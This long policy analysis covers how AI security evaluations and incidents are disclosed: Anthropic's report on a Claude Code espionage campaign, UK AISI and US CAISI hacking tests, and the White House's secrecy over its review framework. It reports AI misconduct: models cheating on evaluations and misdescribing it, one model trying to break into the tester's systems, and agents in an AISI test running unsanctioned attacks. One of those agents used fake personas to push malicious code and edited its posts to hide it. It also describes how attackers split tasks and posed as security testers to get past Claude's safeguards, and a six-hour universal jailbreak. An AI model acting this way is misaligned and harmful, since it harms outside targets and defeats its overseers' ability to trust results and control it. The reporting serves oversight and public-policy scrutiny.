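Gold Eagle handles flaws in software, but companies also need somewhere to report attacks on the AI systems they use. For example, an insurer's AI assistant might read a web page that contains hidden instructions, obey them and send customer files to a stranger. The assistant's developer would need to see the hidden instructions to make the model resist them. Other insurers would need to know the page's address and where the files went.

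CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* of January 2025 describes how to report an attack on an AI system. It draws on two exercises in 2024 in which officials and companies rehearsed their response to such an attack. The playbook's checklists cover what happened, which model and software were involved, how the attacker got in and how widely CISA may share the information. Reporting is voluntary, and victims don't have to complete every item. The playbook also refers companies to the protections in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, so that law's uncertain future affects this channel too.

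A checklist is useful only if the agency has people to act on the answers. CISA has been issuing fewer alerts, which Daniel attributes to lower federal staffing and funding.

In its July 2025 *AI Action Plan*, the Trump administration promised a centre for sharing information about AI threats. Banks, hospitals and other industries already have information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs), where members pool what they know about attacks. The AI centre would do this across all critical infrastructure, led by the Department of Homeland Security with help from CAISI and the National Cyber Director's office. In February 2026 it had no opening date, and the White House didn't mention it when announcing Gold Eagle in July. A private body has used the plan's name for the centre, AI-ISAC, since October 2025, but it isn't the federal centre.

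Companies and officials also need to discuss problems that standard reporting forms don't capture. For nearly two decades they did so through the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council, which the Department of Homeland Security abolished in March 2025. Its successor, ANCHOR-CI, followed in 2026 without the same liability protection. The 2015 law only partly makes up for this, because it protects the sharing of indicators, such as a hostile internet address. It probably doesn't cover a water company manager's admission that the company would need a month to recover from an attack, although that may be more useful to officials.

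### Anthropic's report on a Chinese campaign

Sometimes a company knows about an attack before any agency does and decides for itself what to tell the public. In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed that someone was using Claude Code, its coding agent, to break into other organisations. It investigated for ten days, closed the accounts, informed the victims it had identified and contacted the authorities. On 13 November it published a report in which it blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group and called the campaign the first reported case of cyber espionage run largely by AI.

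The attackers picked about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. They told Claude it was working for a security company on a legitimate test, and split the work into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. Claude then mapped networks, looked for weaknesses, wrote exploits, collected passwords and sorted stolen data. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in for perhaps four to six decisions in each operation. A few of the break-ins succeeded. Claude also made things up, for example by claiming to have passwords that didn't work.

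Security researchers soon complained that the report contained no indicators of compromise, such as addresses that a bank could block. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, argued that defenders couldn't do much with it, and that the attackers had used familiar tools that security products could already detect. Outsiders also couldn't check the 80 to 90% estimate or the attribution to China, which Chinese officials rejected.

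Anthropic had reasons to withhold some details. The exact prompts would have shown other criminals how to deceive the model, and explaining how it identified the group could have helped the group hide better next time. These reasons apply less to internet addresses. The attackers presumably knew they had been found once Anthropic closed their accounts, so publishing the addresses would have taught them little. However, the addresses might have been useless by November, and Anthropic may have shared them privately with victims and the authorities.

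Government reports on hacking groups often have the opposite strengths to reports from AI companies. In August 2025 the NSA, CISA and agencies from a dozen allied countries published an advisory on Chinese state hackers who had entered telephone networks around the world. It listed IP addresses the hackers had used, explained how to search for them and named three Chinese companies that had helped. But it warned that some of the addresses dated from 2021 and might no longer be in use. When hackers used Anthropic's model in a campaign, the company published a report about two months after detecting it. Anthropic could also describe what the hackers asked the model to do, which no victim and few intelligence agencies could have seen.

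Anthropic's report was therefore more useful as evidence for a threat assessment than for blocking the group. Other AI developers could learn from it to look for split-up tasks and false claims of security testing, and governments could learn that a model could carry out most of an intrusion. Publication also exposed an error in the report, which first said that the AI made thousands of requests per second. Anthropic corrected this the next day to thousands of requests in total, often several per second.

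Anthropic also had an interest in how readers interpreted the report. Such reports advertise the power of its models and the quality of its monitoring, and Anthropic used this one to argue that defenders need the same AI. But the company admitted that hackers had persuaded Claude to attack real organisations, which a company concerned only with its image might not have disclosed.

Within weeks, the House homeland security committee asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to testify, and a senior researcher, Logan Graham, appeared for the company at a hearing in December 2025. Members could question Anthropic in public, but they had no independent investigation of the campaign to compare with its answers. An agency with access to the victims' networks and to intelligence on the group could have confirmed or corrected the company's account and added threat indicators.

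Anthropic has committed to giving federal officials advance access to its threat intelligence, according to SC Media. Officials could then check a finding and warn likely victims before attackers learn of it. But if officials ask Anthropic to remove something before publication, readers of the public version may not know that anything was removed.

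## Britain's published tests of AI hacking ability

Britain's AISI tests companies' models itself and publishes many of the results. By contrast, when Anthropic described how hackers had used its model, readers had to take the company's word for what the model could do. AISI is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, with more than 100 technical staff. Its findings come mostly from its own experiments, so it can usually publish them without exposing an informant or a tapped phone.

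Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the general public. AISI had published its own test results by 14 April.

### Puzzles and a practice network

AISI used two kinds of test. The simpler ones are puzzles called capture-the-flag challenges. Each hides a string of letters and numbers, the flag, in a small computer system, and the model has to break in to read it. A puzzle tests one skill, such as attacking a website or working out what a program does without seeing its source code. AISI sorts the puzzles into four levels of difficulty. A data analyst with little security knowledge might solve the easiest, while the hardest require ten or more years' experience.

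The other kind of test is a cyber range, a simulated network that the model attacks from beginning to end. AISI's main range, The Last Ones, imitates a company network with about 20 computers in four sections. The model starts with access to one part of the network and has to steal data from a protected internal database. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), it must scout the network, exploit weaknesses and use stolen login details to move from machine to machine. The attack has 32 steps, grouped into nine milestones, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

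Completing a long chain of steps is much harder than completing any one of them. A model that got each step right 95% of the time and couldn't retry would complete a 32-step attack only about 19% of the time (0.95^32 ≈ 0.19). In practice models do retry, which uses up tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. AISI allowed 100 million tokens per attempt.

### The April and May results

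The AI Security Institute reported that Mythos Preview solved 73% of the expert puzzles. No model could solve any of them before April 2025. Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete the whole network attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 of the attack's 32 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

Three successes in ten attempts are compatible, by a standard calculation, with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The test therefore showed that the model could complete the attack, but gave only a rough idea of how often it would succeed.

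AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it a way in. It couldn't say for sure whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network, because nobody was defending the practice network and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. At a real company, an intruder who tried thousands of passwords might be locked out at the third step. The model also failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial control system. But it got stuck in the ordinary office computing part of that range, so the failure revealed little about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

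In May AISI tested a newer version of the same model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) reports that this version completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10. The newer version's rise from three successes to six could partly be luck, but the first completion of Cooling Tower also suggests that it is more capable. Test results can therefore become outdated even when a model's name doesn't change.

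AISI also revised its estimate of how fast hacking ability is growing. It measures ability by how long a task a model can complete with 80% reliability, based on the time the task would take a human. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figure was 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026 it cut the estimate to 4.7 months, which means nearly sixfold growth in a year instead of nearly threefold. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends, and AISI could not tell whether they marked a new, faster trend.

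These estimates are less exact than they look. AISI had timed people on only a little over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' guesses for the rest. Only six tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. Without that limit, the models succeeded so often that AISI couldn't calculate the figure. However, results from METR, a non-profit that runs similar tests on general programming, implied a doubling time of 4.2 months, so the fast growth probably isn't limited to AISI's tasks.

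A test that models nearly always pass can't show which is more dangerous. In the RAND study *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) argue that useful tests now probably need human defenders who can detect and counter the attack. Such tests cost much more, and their results depend on how good the defenders are. AISI has said it is building ranges with active defences.

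### What AISI left out

The April evaluation contains scores, charts and an outline of the attack, but no puzzle solutions, working exploits or logs of the commands the model ran. AISI did not explain these omissions, but there are good reasons for them. It builds its ranges around weaknesses that are common in real companies, such as unpatched software and reused passwords, so a full record of a successful attack would also show readers how to attack those companies. Published solutions would also spoil the tests, because models with internet access sometimes search for the answers.

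AISI also delays publishing some findings. It made the 4.7-month estimate internally in February and published it in May. During 2025 it measured how far freely downloadable models lagged behind the best ones, but it didn't publish an analysis of this until July 2026.

The results AISI published in April gave attackers very little help. Ordinary criminals couldn't get the model it tested, and Anthropic had already advertised the model's abilities. The most practical detail was that results kept improving as AISI used more tokens, which anyone running such an attack would soon notice. A foreign intelligence service might have taken the results as a reason to steal the model or build its own, but Anthropic's announcement had already given it that reason.

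### What publication changed

AISI's evaluation had its clearest effect on the argument about whether Mythos Preview was as capable as Anthropic claimed. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, took it as independent support for the company. Others remained unconvinced. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, wrote that some early independent tests suggested the model was a version of Opus 4.6 tuned for a handful of benchmarks. Sam Altman, who runs Anthropic's rival OpenAI, spoke of "fear-based marketing".

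AISI's figures count against Newport's reading, since Opus 4.6 never completed the network attack. But they confirm only part of Anthropic's claims. AISI had planted the weaknesses in its practice network, whereas Anthropic also said the model could find unknown flaws in real software. AISI listed that ability as something to study later.

The results can also serve as an advertisement. Banks and ministries can use a government ranking of models' hacking ability to choose a product for their own defence, so AISI can't warn about the top model without also promoting it. AISI published the tests' limits alongside the results, but a sales team can quote only the score.

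The government used the findings almost at once. On 15 April, two ministers published *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026), an open letter to business leaders that cited AISI's test as evidence that attacks no longer depended on a few highly skilled criminals. The ministers asked boards to discuss cyber risk at their next meeting, get certified under the government's Cyber Essentials scheme and sign up for the NCSC's free warnings of possible attacks. Six days later, a director of the communications regulator Ofcom told operators of essential services to assess the risk from frontier models and said that Ofcom would check their progress. Her letter, *Cyber Security implications of Frontier AI* (Black, 2026), linked to AISI's evaluation.

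The letters reported AISI's findings less precisely. AISI had called the model "a step up" from earlier ones. Kendall and Jarvis called it "substantially more capable" than any that AISI had assessed, and Black called it "incrementally more capable". The ministers also wrote that "frontier model capabilities" were doubling every four months, which implies eightfold growth in a year. AISI's estimate covered only hacking tasks and implied sixfold growth. Anyone who received either letter could check the published evaluation and its caveats, but the doubling estimate wasn't public until May, so for a month readers had only the ministers' version.

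It is much less certain that any of this made companies safer. Ministers could have written the same letter after a private briefing. AISI advised installing updates, controlling access, configuring systems securely and keeping good logs. The ministers acknowledged that they recommended the same measures against traditional attacks, so the test gave companies a reason to act now but no new instructions. Neither AISI nor the ministers have published figures on how many boards held the discussion or how many firms patched faster as a result.

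### A safeguard bypass in six hours

Later in April OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which was about as good as Mythos Preview at AISI's puzzles. Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI made a version available to everyone and relied on safeguards to block dangerous requests from people it hadn't vetted. AISI tested those safeguards before the launch, and after six hours of work its experts had developed a universal jailbreak, a general method of bypassing them. The jailbreak worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied for the test, and it also worked in long sessions with the model acting as an agent.

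OpenAI reported this in its safety documentation for the model, without describing the method. It then changed the safeguards several times, but the version it gave AISI to recheck had a configuration problem, so AISI could not verify that the final safeguards worked. OpenAI said the final safeguards blocked all the serious bypasses that other outside testers had found and verified.

Publishing the existence of the bypass was a sensible compromise. Customers and legislators learned that a skilled team had needed less than a working day to get past the safeguards and that no independent party had confirmed the repair, while criminals, who already assume that safeguards have gaps, learned little. In February 2026 AISI also published work on an automated technique for generating universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Such a technique is riskier to publish than news of a single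 bypass, because attackers could use it again after a developer closes the first gap. But publishing it can also show every developer at once that its defences need work.

Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) used the case to argue that companies still judge the safety of their own models. AISI had no power to delay the launch while it checked the fix, and OpenAI had no obligation to follow its advice. AISI calls its work with OpenAI and Anthropic voluntary. A company that disliked a published result could give AISI less time with its next model, or none. No public evidence shows that AISI has softened a finding for this reason, and it did allow an embarrassing one to be published. But outsiders can't see any findings that AISI and a company agreed to leave out.

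Companies' responses to outside tests are generally hard to trace. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, examined 449 evaluation reports by governments, academics and independent testers and identified 179 findings of significant risk. For 154 of them, or 86%, it found no public record of the company making a specific and proportionate change in response. Policymakers had taken up 40 of a wider set of 211 adverse findings, but only one case led to binding action. Companies may have fixed problems without announcing it or crediting the tester, so the true response rate is probably higher. OpenAI's changes to GPT-5.5 are on record, but AISI has not confirmed them.

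### Models that anyone can download

AISI doesn't need a company's permission to test an open-weight model. The developer can't monitor the model's users or ban them, and anyone with the files can remove its safeguards. Once an open-weight model matches Mythos Preview's hacking ability, restricting access to Mythos Preview will no longer keep that ability from criminals. The lag between the best closed models and the best open ones therefore roughly measures how long defenders have to prepare.

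In July 2026 AISI put the lag between leading open-weight models and the frontier in hacking ability at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) shows that the lag depends on the test. GLM-5.2, from June 2026, matched Opus 4.6, from February 2026, on the puzzles, but only Opus 4.5, from November 2025, on the practice networks.

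Later that month AISI and CAISI jointly assessed Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose developer planned to release the weights by 27 July. They published the results even though the White House had told CAISI the previous month to stop publishing its assessments. Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones once, according to CAISI (2026). The table compares results on that range.

| Model | Results published | Average steps completed, of 32 | Complete attacks in 10 attempts |
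|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April | 16 | 0 |
| Mythos Preview, first version | April | 22 | 3 |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | May | Not stated | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | May | Not stated | 3 |
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | July | 11 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | July | 17 | 1 |

The size of the lag depends on the measure. Kimi K3 was close to Opus 4.6 in average steps, which put it about five months behind, but it was little more than three months behind Mythos Preview when judged by a single complete attack. It was further behind on a separate test of writing exploits for the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, where it failed to run its own code on the target in any of 41 tasks, while the strongest models succeeded in 20 on average.

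Publishing the lag is harder to justify than publishing the Mythos Preview scores. AISI named the open-weight model that was best at hacking, reported that safeguards had barely hindered its tests, and estimated that a full attempt on the practice network with that model cost $46. An attempt with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a weaker open-weight model, cost $1.19. A moderately skilled criminal could use this information to choose a model. But the models and their prices were already public, and a criminal could find the best one by trying a few over a weekend. A hospital's security manager is much less likely to test them, and can use the estimate to argue for a budget this year instead of next.

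### Models that cheat in the tests

A model can get a high score by cheating, for example by searching the internet for the solution or attacking the software that runs the test instead of the target. AISI checked five leading models for this, running each 475 times, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it*. All five tried to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives GPT-5.4's rate as 14.1% of runs. More capable models did not cheat more often.

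An automated monitor counted the attempts and may have missed some, so the rates are minimums. Asking the models didn't help much, because they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that staff read the records of its published tests by hand and that, as far as the institute knows, no reported score depends on successful cheating. AISI can't rule out cheating that nobody noticed. Readers don't have the records, so they have to trust AISI, and the work of checking grows with every model. Undetected cheating would make a model look better at the task than it is, which would suit a developer that wants to advertise it.

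One model in the study received a puzzle that a set-up error had made impossible to solve. It wrote a program, ran it on an outside internet service and used it to try to get into AISI's systems. The attempt failed and set off a security alert. AISI published this account on 21 July 2026. A more serious case began four days later.

### An incident in AISI's own tests

On 28 July AISI's security team noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Within an hour staff had stopped all the runs and isolated the machines. AISI had run one hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), staff found from the records that in 10 of these runs AI agents had gone beyond the task and taken 19 actions against real people and organisations on the internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in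 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, then used accounts in the names of several invented people to press a maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer refused the change. AISI found no resulting harm, but said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

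AISI had given the agents open internet access and had the developers' misuse filters switched off, to measure the most the models could do. It hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to treat the task as impossible within the rules. The mistake explains only part of the behaviour, since agents sometimes broke the rules even when they had what they needed. AISI's own study had just described a model that reacted to an impossible task by attacking over the open internet. AISI acknowledged that it had been too slow to reconsider the risk of internet access as models improved.

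Before publishing, AISI told GitHub, which hosted the project, and worked with it to remove what the agent had left behind and notify the users the agent had contacted. The public account leaves out the project's name. AISI, a government body, was applying coordinated disclosure to its own mistake, and the account gave other testers something specific to copy or avoid. AISI now requires its staff to justify internet access and is adding monitors that can block an agent during a test. It also asked METR for an independent review.

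The law firm Pinsent Masons noted that some commentators wondered whether even the incidents in this report were a stunt to show off the developers' models. That seems unlikely, because the facts AISI chose to publish embarrassed AISI as well as Anthropic. AISI also kept looking for the problem in other models. In September it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks of the same kind in simulations, and did so more often than OpenAI's earlier models.

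## The United States stops publishing its AI model tests

CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, tests many of the same models but has told the public much less about them. By 5 May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations and published three under the CAISI name, all on Chinese models. Within weeks, White House officials told it to stop publishing them.

### What CAISI published

The first report, published on 30 September 2025, compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four from OpenAI and Anthropic on 19 benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. Some of the benchmarks were public, and CAISI had built others with universities and other agencies. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the best American model solved over 20% more of the hacking and software engineering tasks than DeepSeek's best.

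The security results were more useful to a company choosing a model. CAISI ran the models as agents in a simulated workplace and tried to divert them with malicious instructions. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely to follow them as agents built on leading American models. Some of the DeepSeek agents sent phishing emails, ran malware or gave away login details. With a common jailbreak, the same DeepSeek model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. A firm planning to build a customer service agent on DeepSeek could act on those figures without knowing how CAISI had worded the attacks.

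A shorter report followed in December. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* found the model to be the most capable from China so far, but only modestly better than DeepSeek's.

The report of 1 May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026), tried to express in a single figure how far one model was behind another. CAISI adapted a method from educational testing called item response theory. It gives each model an ability, θ, and each task a difficulty, δ, and assumes that the chance of success depends on the difference between them:

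P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI estimated each model's ability and each task's difficulty from the record of which models had solved which tasks. A model solves a task half the time when its ability equals the task's difficulty, and every 400 extra points of ability multiply its odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. GPT-5.5's 460-point lead over the DeepSeek model gives it about a 93% chance of solving a task that the DeepSeek model would solve half the time.

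V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months old. By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro was level with American models only two months old. The estimates differ because they rely on different tests. V4 Pro roughly matched Opus 4.6 on public science and mathematics benchmarks but did much worse on tests that DeepSeek hadn't reported. It scored 44% on a programming test that CAISI had kept private, compared with 60% for Opus 4.6. On a set of hacking puzzles, it scored 32%, which CAISI estimated from a sample, compared with 46% for Opus 4.6.

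A model can do better on public tests because it has seen similar questions in training, or because its developer chooses to report tests on which it scores well. When two models both score above 90% on a test, their scores also can't differ by much. CAISI had committed to its list of tests in advance, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it was running the model properly.

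The eight-month figure is an average in which mathematics counts as much as hacking, so it doesn't measure how long defenders have to prepare. For GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, CAISI later found a lag of about six months overall but only about four in hacking.

An obvious criticism of the three reports is that they all evaluated a rival country's products and included American models only for comparison. CAISI was following Trump's AI Action Plan, which directed it to publish evaluations of Chinese frontier models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the first report as proof that "American AI dominates", which gave readers a reason to wonder what CAISI would have published if the results had been different.

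The May report partly eases that doubt. In 2025 CAISI had found that an American model did similar work to DeepSeek's best for 35% less, but in 2026 it reported that V4 Pro was cheaper than the comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. The centre also published two tests of American models with its British counterpart in late 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute, but NIST's news pages list no later tests of that kind.

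### What other agencies could see

The TRAINS taskforce, which CAISI convenes, could give other parts of the government more information than the public gets. When NIST announced the taskforce in November 2024, its founding members came from the Defense Department, including the NSA; the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories; Homeland Security, including CISA; and the National Institutes of Health. More agencies have joined since, but NIST didn't name them in its May 2026 announcement.

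NIST said in that announcement that staff from across government may take part in CAISI's evaluations and that they regularly give feedback through the taskforce. For example, a specialist from a weapons laboratory might read a model's answers about nuclear materials and point out which ones would really help someone build a bomb. NIST has not said whether every taskforce member sees every result.

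The nuclear example also suggests why some testing has moved into classified settings, although NIST gave no reason. Anyone marking a model's answer has to know the correct answer, which may be secret if the question is about weapon design or a military network. A classified setting also better protects models that developers supply without their usual safeguards.

The NSA and CISA could therefore already learn from CAISI's work and contribute to it when Trump's June order gave them their own testing process.

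### The instruction to stop

Trump's order of 2 June called for the classified hacking benchmark and a voluntary framework for reviewing models before release, both within 60 days. Under the framework, a developer can ask whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model". It can then give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive the model, and help choose those partners. According to the Federal Register text, nothing in this part of the order authorises a compulsory licence.

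Officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told CAISI to stop publishing while they put the order into effect. The Wall Street Journal reported the instruction a week later, and its unnamed sources described both a struggle for control and a concern for secrecy. According to the Hindustan Times version of the report, some officials were annoyed that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. In May, White House officials had also made CAISI take down its announcement of new testing agreements with AI companies.

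The halt was not complete, because CAISI published two more assessments in July. The table lists all five that it published under that name.

| Published | Chinese model | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | Behind American models in performance and security |
| 12 December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | A modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1 |
| 1 May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About eight months behind |
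| July 2026, after the halt | GLM-5.2 | Level with an American model from February in hacking |
| 23 July 2026, after the halt | Kimi K3, tested with AISI | Well below the leading models in hacking |

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is dated 8 July but gives the company's market value on 17 July, so it came out at least five weeks after the news of the halt. It also includes hacking scores for American models, which CAISI tested with some safeguards switched off. On the Chrome exploit-writing test, Mythos Preview earned 57% of the available points, GPT-5.5 41% and GLM-5.2 21%. CAISI could therefore still publish the hacking scores of the best American models if the report was about a Chinese model. Officials have not explained whether the instruction exempted Chinese models or whether someone approved these two reports individually.

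CAISI's director, Chris Fall, resigned that month after three months in the job, according to Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls*. The White House had removed his predecessor, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. The centre took its new name, CAISSI, in the autumn.

On 8 November the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) found that the centre had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent leader. Two former officials said the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer the Associated Press' specific questions about the centre. By early December there was no sign that the centre had resumed publishing its assessments.

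By then CAISI had other possible reasons for not publishing besides the June instruction. It had lost staff and two directors, and its small budget had not grown. But the White House was not simply trying to close the centre. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that in July Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told a House committee that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources". A bill before Congress would double its funding.

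One of the centre's projects did reach the public in October, when Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models, released DualChem. Scale had developed the set of 600 chemistry questions with the centre under a 2025 agreement. The answer to each question, such as how to synthesise a particular protein, has both harmless and dangerous uses. Scale tested about 30 models, which answered about half the questions correctly on average, and the best answered two thirds correctly. The models usually answered even when they identified that the information could be misused, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.

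Scale published these results but withheld the test data so that models couldn't learn it. Chemical weapons are at least as sensitive a subject as hacking, so DualChem shows that the government could let a partner publish some results without revealing the test.

### A seven-page framework

The order made the hacking benchmark classified but not the review framework, so policymakers and companies expected to read the framework. On 3 August the White House said the framework was complete but would not disclose its contents. An official told Axios that "just because things are unclassified that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). The next day officials told a handful of companies that they would not publish the framework, though they planned a public event to promote it, according to Semafor's *White House's AI framework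 close-hold fuels industry concerns*.

Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act and sued four agencies on 1 September. Two weeks later the White House science office released 132 pages of records, almost entirely blacked out. Marcus (2026) wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that the records disclosed little beyond the involvement of two senior officials.

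On 30 October the National Cyber Director's office withheld the remaining 30 records it had found, totalling 60 pages. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that it did so despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the index that came with the refusal. One record is the framework, which is seven pages long and dated 31 July. Another is a draft executive order on AI security. The other 28 are mostly emails telling AI companies which trusted partners may use a covered model before its release.

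The government has a good reason to withhold the partners' names. Each partner has early access to a model that is unusually good at hacking, so a list would tell thieves where to look for it. The legal grounds for withholding the framework are less convincing. The government cited the national security exemption, which covers only properly classified information, but the official who spoke to Axios in August had defended withholding the framework even if it was unclassified. The government also cited the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects threat indicators and defensive measures, but a set of procedures written by the government isn't obviously either one. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these claims.

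### Reasons to keep test results secret

The White House has said little about why it wants secrecy, but there are serious arguments for it. One is that published scores could help foreign intelligence services find software flaws that the NSA has kept for its own operations. Suppose the NSA tested a model on such flaws and published a score of 12 out of 20. A foreign service would learn that the NSA holds at least 20 of them and that the model can find most of them. It could then run that model on popular phones and browsers to look for the same flaws. CAISI's published hacking tests avoid this danger because they use public puzzles and flaws that already have fixes.

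Results can also show an adversary which model to steal or jailbreak. This matters most before release, when only the developer and the government may know what a model can do. If a spy learned on the first day of a 30-day review that a model could write exploits for phones, he would have a month to try to steal it before most defenders could use it. A finding might also combine test results with intelligence. For example, an agency that explained why it tested a model against one brand of industrial controller might reveal that it knew of a plan to attack that brand.

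Another risk is that developers will train their models on the tests. Max Fenkell of Scale AI told FedScoop that models learn tests that circulate widely, and V4 Pro's weaker results on less familiar tests are consistent with this. Developers usually want high scores, but the June order could give them a reason to want low ones, because a high score brings a government review. A company that knew the tasks could train its model to fail them. The NSA and anyone relying on it would then underestimate the model.

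The government might also want to keep its lead. The Semafor column *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* argued that the framework's real use is to give the government early knowledge of what models can do in attack and defence. An agency that wants to use a new model against a foreign network before the network's owners prepare has little reason to announce what the model can do.

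These arguments justify hiding test questions, records of what the models did and anything that reveals the NSA's own flaws. They also justify delaying some results until after a model's release. They are much weaker reasons to withhold a summary score for a model already on sale, such as the one AISI published for GPT-5.5. They also fit poorly with CAISI's decision to report in July that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for hacking at its release and that it had refused none of ten exploit-writing tasks. If officials were mainly worried about directing criminals to a useful tool, they would have had more reason to withhold that report than one on a restricted American model.

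Until a company releases a model to the public, only the company and the government can test it, whereas criminals can test an open-weight model themselves. A defender of the policy could cite this difference in reply, but it mostly disappears after the release.

### Arguments for publishing

In a letter of 26 June, Republican senator Ted Budd welcomed the NSA's expertise and asked officials to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He argued that open findings help other researchers build better tests, and that CAISI's reports on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe products. His second argument supports the kind of report CAISI could still publish in July. It gives less support for publishing tests of American models, although their customers also need to know how easily someone can hijack an agent.

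OpenAI also defended CAISI, mainly its role rather than its publications. In June it called for giving the centre more money and responsibility, and the company's global affairs chief, Chris Lehane, praised the centre's testing and its relationships with companies. OpenAI had a commercial interest in this, since the Journal reported that companies might worry about security officials delaying their releases. OpenAI's support is good evidence that developers trusted CAISI's testers, but it doesn't show that the company wanted the results made public.

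Civil-liberties groups were more concerned with how the government uses its power over AI companies. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026), Protect Democracy's account of its lawsuit, argues that the administration has used regulation to make companies compete for its favour, and that secret criteria would make this easier. The order does not give the government power to choose which models companies may release, although Allen writes as if it already does so. But officials had used export controls against Anthropic's Fable 5 that summer, so a company might not feel free to refuse a "voluntary" review.

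On 9 September, 28 organisations asked Trump to release the framework. They ranged from the left-leaning Center for American Progress to the free-market group Americans for Prosperity. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), they accepted that parts might have to stay secret, but wanted the standards, requirements and structure made public. They warned that sharing rules only with the largest companies would disadvantage smaller and open-source developers. Semafor reported a similar concern in the industry, that unbriefed companies might not volunteer because they didn't know what they would be agreeing to. Secrecy could therefore leave the NSA with fewer models to test.

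Most of this criticism is about the rules for testing, which should be much safer to publish than the results. Knowing how long a review lasts, who may see the model and how to appeal doesn't help a developer pass the test. If a few lines of the seven pages would reveal the threshold for a covered model, the government could black out those lines.

The case for publishing test results depends on the kind of risk. The Associated Press compared AI testing with car crash tests, whose results the government shares with the public. The comparison works well for tests of whether agents break rules or obey a stranger's instructions, because customers can use the results to choose a safer product. It works less well for tests of hacking ability, because those results could help attackers, while a crash test score doesn't help anyone cause a crash. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal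 policy institute, told the Associated Press that the administration was treating model safety as a national security matter, which overshadowed risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. A rule designed for hacking tests could therefore also hide results that are harmless to publish.

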